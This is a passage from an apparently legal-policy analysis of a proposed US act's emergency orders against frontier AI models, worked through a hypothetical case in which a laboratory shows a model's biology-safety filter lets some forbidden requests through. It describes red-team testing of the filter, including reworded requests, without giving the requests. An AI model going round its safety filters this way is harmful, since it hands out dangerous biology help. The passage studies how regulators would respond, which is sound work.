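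The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if it isn't already publicly available. A broken filter therefore would not automatically qualify. The laboratory would need evidence that the model's answers to forbidden questions contain something dangerous that a textbook or website doesn't.

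The Secretary can begin with a provisional order after making a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain so in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. The order lapses after 45 days at most.

The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, or on day 45 if that comes sooner. A developer that applies on the first day can expect a decision by day 31 and the end of the provisional order by day 38. One that waits until the tenth day may get its decision on day 40. The Secretary then has five days to issue a final order, which requires a full written finding and a provisional order that is still in force. If the provisional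 order lapses first, the Secretary can't issue another unless the facts are materially different, which gives the government a strong incentive to meet its deadlines.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal.

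At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting, the term means roughly a reasonable belief, which is less than "more likely than not", and is enough to suspend a company temporarily. That standard suits a 45-day order, but the same evidence can also lead to a final order that the Secretary renews repeatedly.

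The hearing's biggest weakness is that the Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, judges the Secretary's own order. A developer can't normally challenge a provisional order in court, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. It can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Pilots regulated by the FAA get an independent review much sooner.

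Anyone bound by an order who breaks it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators risk ten years in prison. The bill also makes these orders the only way for the federal government to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Informal pressure of the kind critics saw in the GPT-5.6 launch would therefore become unenforceable if such a risk was the reason for it. A future challenge office could still revoke an approval because the filing was false, but to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it would need a law that expressly mentioned this section of the bill.

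### Who may ask for an order, or for its end

No outsider has a right to ask for an emergency order. An IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but the Secretary only has to consider it. Only the very largest developers need an IVO, so no independent body has a duty to warn the Secretary about a smaller developer's model, even though the Secretary can issue an order against any developer of a frontier model. Developers of every size must report their own critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a filter failing in a test doesn't count as a critical safety incident. The laboratory can write to the Secretary, but the Secretary doesn't have to answer.

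Only the developer may apply to have an order rescinded, and the Secretary must grant or refuse the application within 14 days. The Secretary must end the order if the developer has met the order's conditions or if the danger is no longer imminent. The Secretary can reject a second application without a full review if it contains nothing new.

A hospital that depends on the model therefore can't ask for an exemption, and the laboratory can't object if it believes the repaired filter still fails. The laboratory might not know about the order in time, because the Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days but has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. The bill could at least let affected customers and the original challenger submit short written comments before the Secretary decides on a rescission, since fourteen days is enough time to read them.

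### Copies, customers and the next model

By the time the office revokes a model's approval, there may be thousands of copies of the model and products based on it. If the developer published the weights, revocation can't recall the copies, and Smith notes that anyone who downloads such a model can also modify it.

The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order against a model to altered versions of it, such as those made by further training, compression or merging with another model, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The order also covers new models trained substantially on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings, but only those developed after the Secretary serves it. If the developer trained a smaller model on the original's answers before then, the Secretary would have to name that model separately.

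The order lists models, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know about the order and act together with them. It would probably cover a cloud company that keeps selling the model on the developer's behalf, but would not cover a stranger who downloaded a copy in March and runs it at home. Courts read similar wording in ordinary injunctions as excluding independent outsiders.

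Extending an order to modified versions makes sense if the danger comes from information stored in the model. If only the separate filter is faulty, the extension may be too broad, because a version with a working filter may be safe. The rule on new models has a larger side effect, because developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers, so an order against this year's model could also block next year's. An order issued because of a faulty filter should exclude new models that have passed their own tests.

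When a model's licence is revoked, paying customers lose the service immediately, and some of them run services for others. A clinic's appointment assistant may use the model without any patient knowing. Saparning would publish each revocation in a log that operators and insurers can check, and would have insurers make cover conditional on a valid certificate. That would make the revocation effective, but the clinic could lose its insurance as soon as the office acted, before it had found another model. EU law distinguishes between withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which also takes products back from users or disables them. An AI office could order withdrawal first and set a later date for recall.

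Revocation also needs an effective date. Under EU trademark law, a mark that the office should never have registered loses its effect from the beginning, while a mark that fell out of use normally loses it from the day of the challenger's application. An AI law could similarly treat a registration based on a false filing as invalid from the start, and a changed model as unapproved from the day of the change. If someone found a new way around an honest developer's filter, the revocation should apply only from the date of the decision. In each case, customers who relied on the register should not be penalised for past use.

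Losing an approval shouldn't bar an honest developer from applying again, but its next application should explain what failed and include an independent test of the fix. A developer that lied could face a waiting period, or have to pay for a full examination of its next few models.

### Narrowing, conditions and staged withdrawal

European opposition divisions amend more patents than they revoke. Narrowing a patent's text helps competitors by giving them more freedom, but narrowing an AI filing may have no practical effect. In a registry without standards, a developer could make its entry true by deleting the claim that its filter works, while the model went on answering the same requests. An amendment should therefore limit who may use the model or what it may do, as well as correct the text.

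The FRONTIER Act allows this kind of precision. An emergency order can apply to particular customers, uses or means of access, or only when the model lacks a specified safeguard. Smith's separate licences for data centres, training and release would also allow it, because the office could withdraw the release licence while letting the developer continue the training needed for a repair.

The formula from the earlier discussion of proof shows why partial measures matter before the office has reached a decision. The office should act when the probability that the challenge is right exceeds *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the loss if the challenge is wrong and *H* the harm prevented if it is right. The figures below, for a 30-day hearing, are invented:

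| Measure | Loss if the challenge is wrong | Harm prevented if it is right | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | $90 million | $10 million | 90% |
| Limit it to vetted businesses | $20 million | $9 million | 69% |
| Make it refuse all questions about laboratory biology | $1 million | $8 million | 11% |

The office could impose the narrow measure based on the laboratory's record alone, but would need near-certainty to suspend the model. If the harm at stake were $1 billion instead of $10 million, and suspension were the only measure available, a probability of about 8% would justify it. But if the narrow measure still prevented 80% of the harm, suspension would prevent another $200 million of harm and add $89 million of losses, so the office should suspend the model only if the probability were above 31%. This all assumes that the cruder block holds up better than the filter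 it replaces, which the expert would have to test.

A condition with a deadline, such as installing a working filter within 14 days, suits a developer that made an honest mistake. The developer might block only the exact requests in the laboratory's record, so the expert should test the repair with reworded requests that the developer hasn't seen.

Staged withdrawal suits a model that many services depend on. The developer could stop accepting new customers on the first day, close the public app after a week, and give hospitals two months to switch. Illinois had a similar arrangement for drivers, and the truck driver in the 1977 case received a restricted permit about six weeks after applying. A hospital would need a permit to keep using the model sooner, preferably before the withdrawal took effect.

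### Paying for a wrong revocation

If the office takes a sound model off the market, the developer will probably bear the loss. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders provides no compensation, and courts can usually overturn a federal agency's decision but not award damages. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Mark and Scher warn, without settling the question, that this might apply to a developer that has invested heavily in a model. Such a claim would be difficult to win if the restriction was temporary, because in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation.

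Making the challenger pay for a wrongful suspension would be simpler but much more harmful. In private lawsuits, a party that wants an American court to stop its opponent before trial normally has to deposit money in case it turns out to be wrong. In Germany, a patent owner who wins such an order may owe damages if the patent is later found invalid. These rules work in disputes between companies, where the one seeking the order expects to profit from it. A university laboratory gains nothing from having a model suspended, and a deposit of even a few million dollars would prevent it from filing a challenge. Only challengers who forge evidence or hide what they know should owe damages.

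The remaining choice is whether the developer bears the whole loss from a wrong suspension or shares it. Developers can insure against a few weeks' interruption more easily than their customers can. A fund from registration fees could pay small developers and customers a capped amount. Full compensation from public money would be expensive, and an official who feared a billion-dollar bill might leave a dangerous model on sale. People harmed by that model could seldom prove that the official's delay was the cause.

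### The filter case from start to finish

The following timeline assumes that in 2028 the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are in force and a separate challenge office must rule within 120 days. It also assumes that the laboratory found answers that are in no public source.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | The office registers the model after checking that the file is complete | None |
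| June 12 | The laboratory files its petition, and the office orders the developer to keep its logs | None, because the model is still in use |
| June 14 | The office opens a case, sends the developer the evidence and appoints an expert | Two days, to match the danger |
| June 21 | The expert reports that 27 of 200 requests got through, and the Secretary gives the developer two days to respond | The bill sets no minimum |
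| June 23 | The Secretary serves a provisional order that makes the model refuse questions about laboratory biology | Lapses on August 7 at the latest |
| July 3 | The developer applies for a hearing | Last possible day |
| August 2 | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | 30 days from the application |
| August 4 | The Secretary issues a final order and publishes it | Lapses on November 2 unless renewed |
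| August 18 | The developer applies for rescission with a new filter | Possible at any time |
| September 1 | The expert's new test succeeds, and the Secretary rescinds the order | 14 days from the application |
| October 10 | The office finds that the original claim was false but honest, corrects the entry and requires a fresh test every three months | 120 days from the petition |

The model was on sale with a broken filter for more than five months before June 23, and no deadline in the table could have shortened that period. The first restriction came 11 days after the petition.

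At the European patent office's average speed, the first decision would come in about May 2030, and a developer that lost and appealed could keep its approval until 2032.
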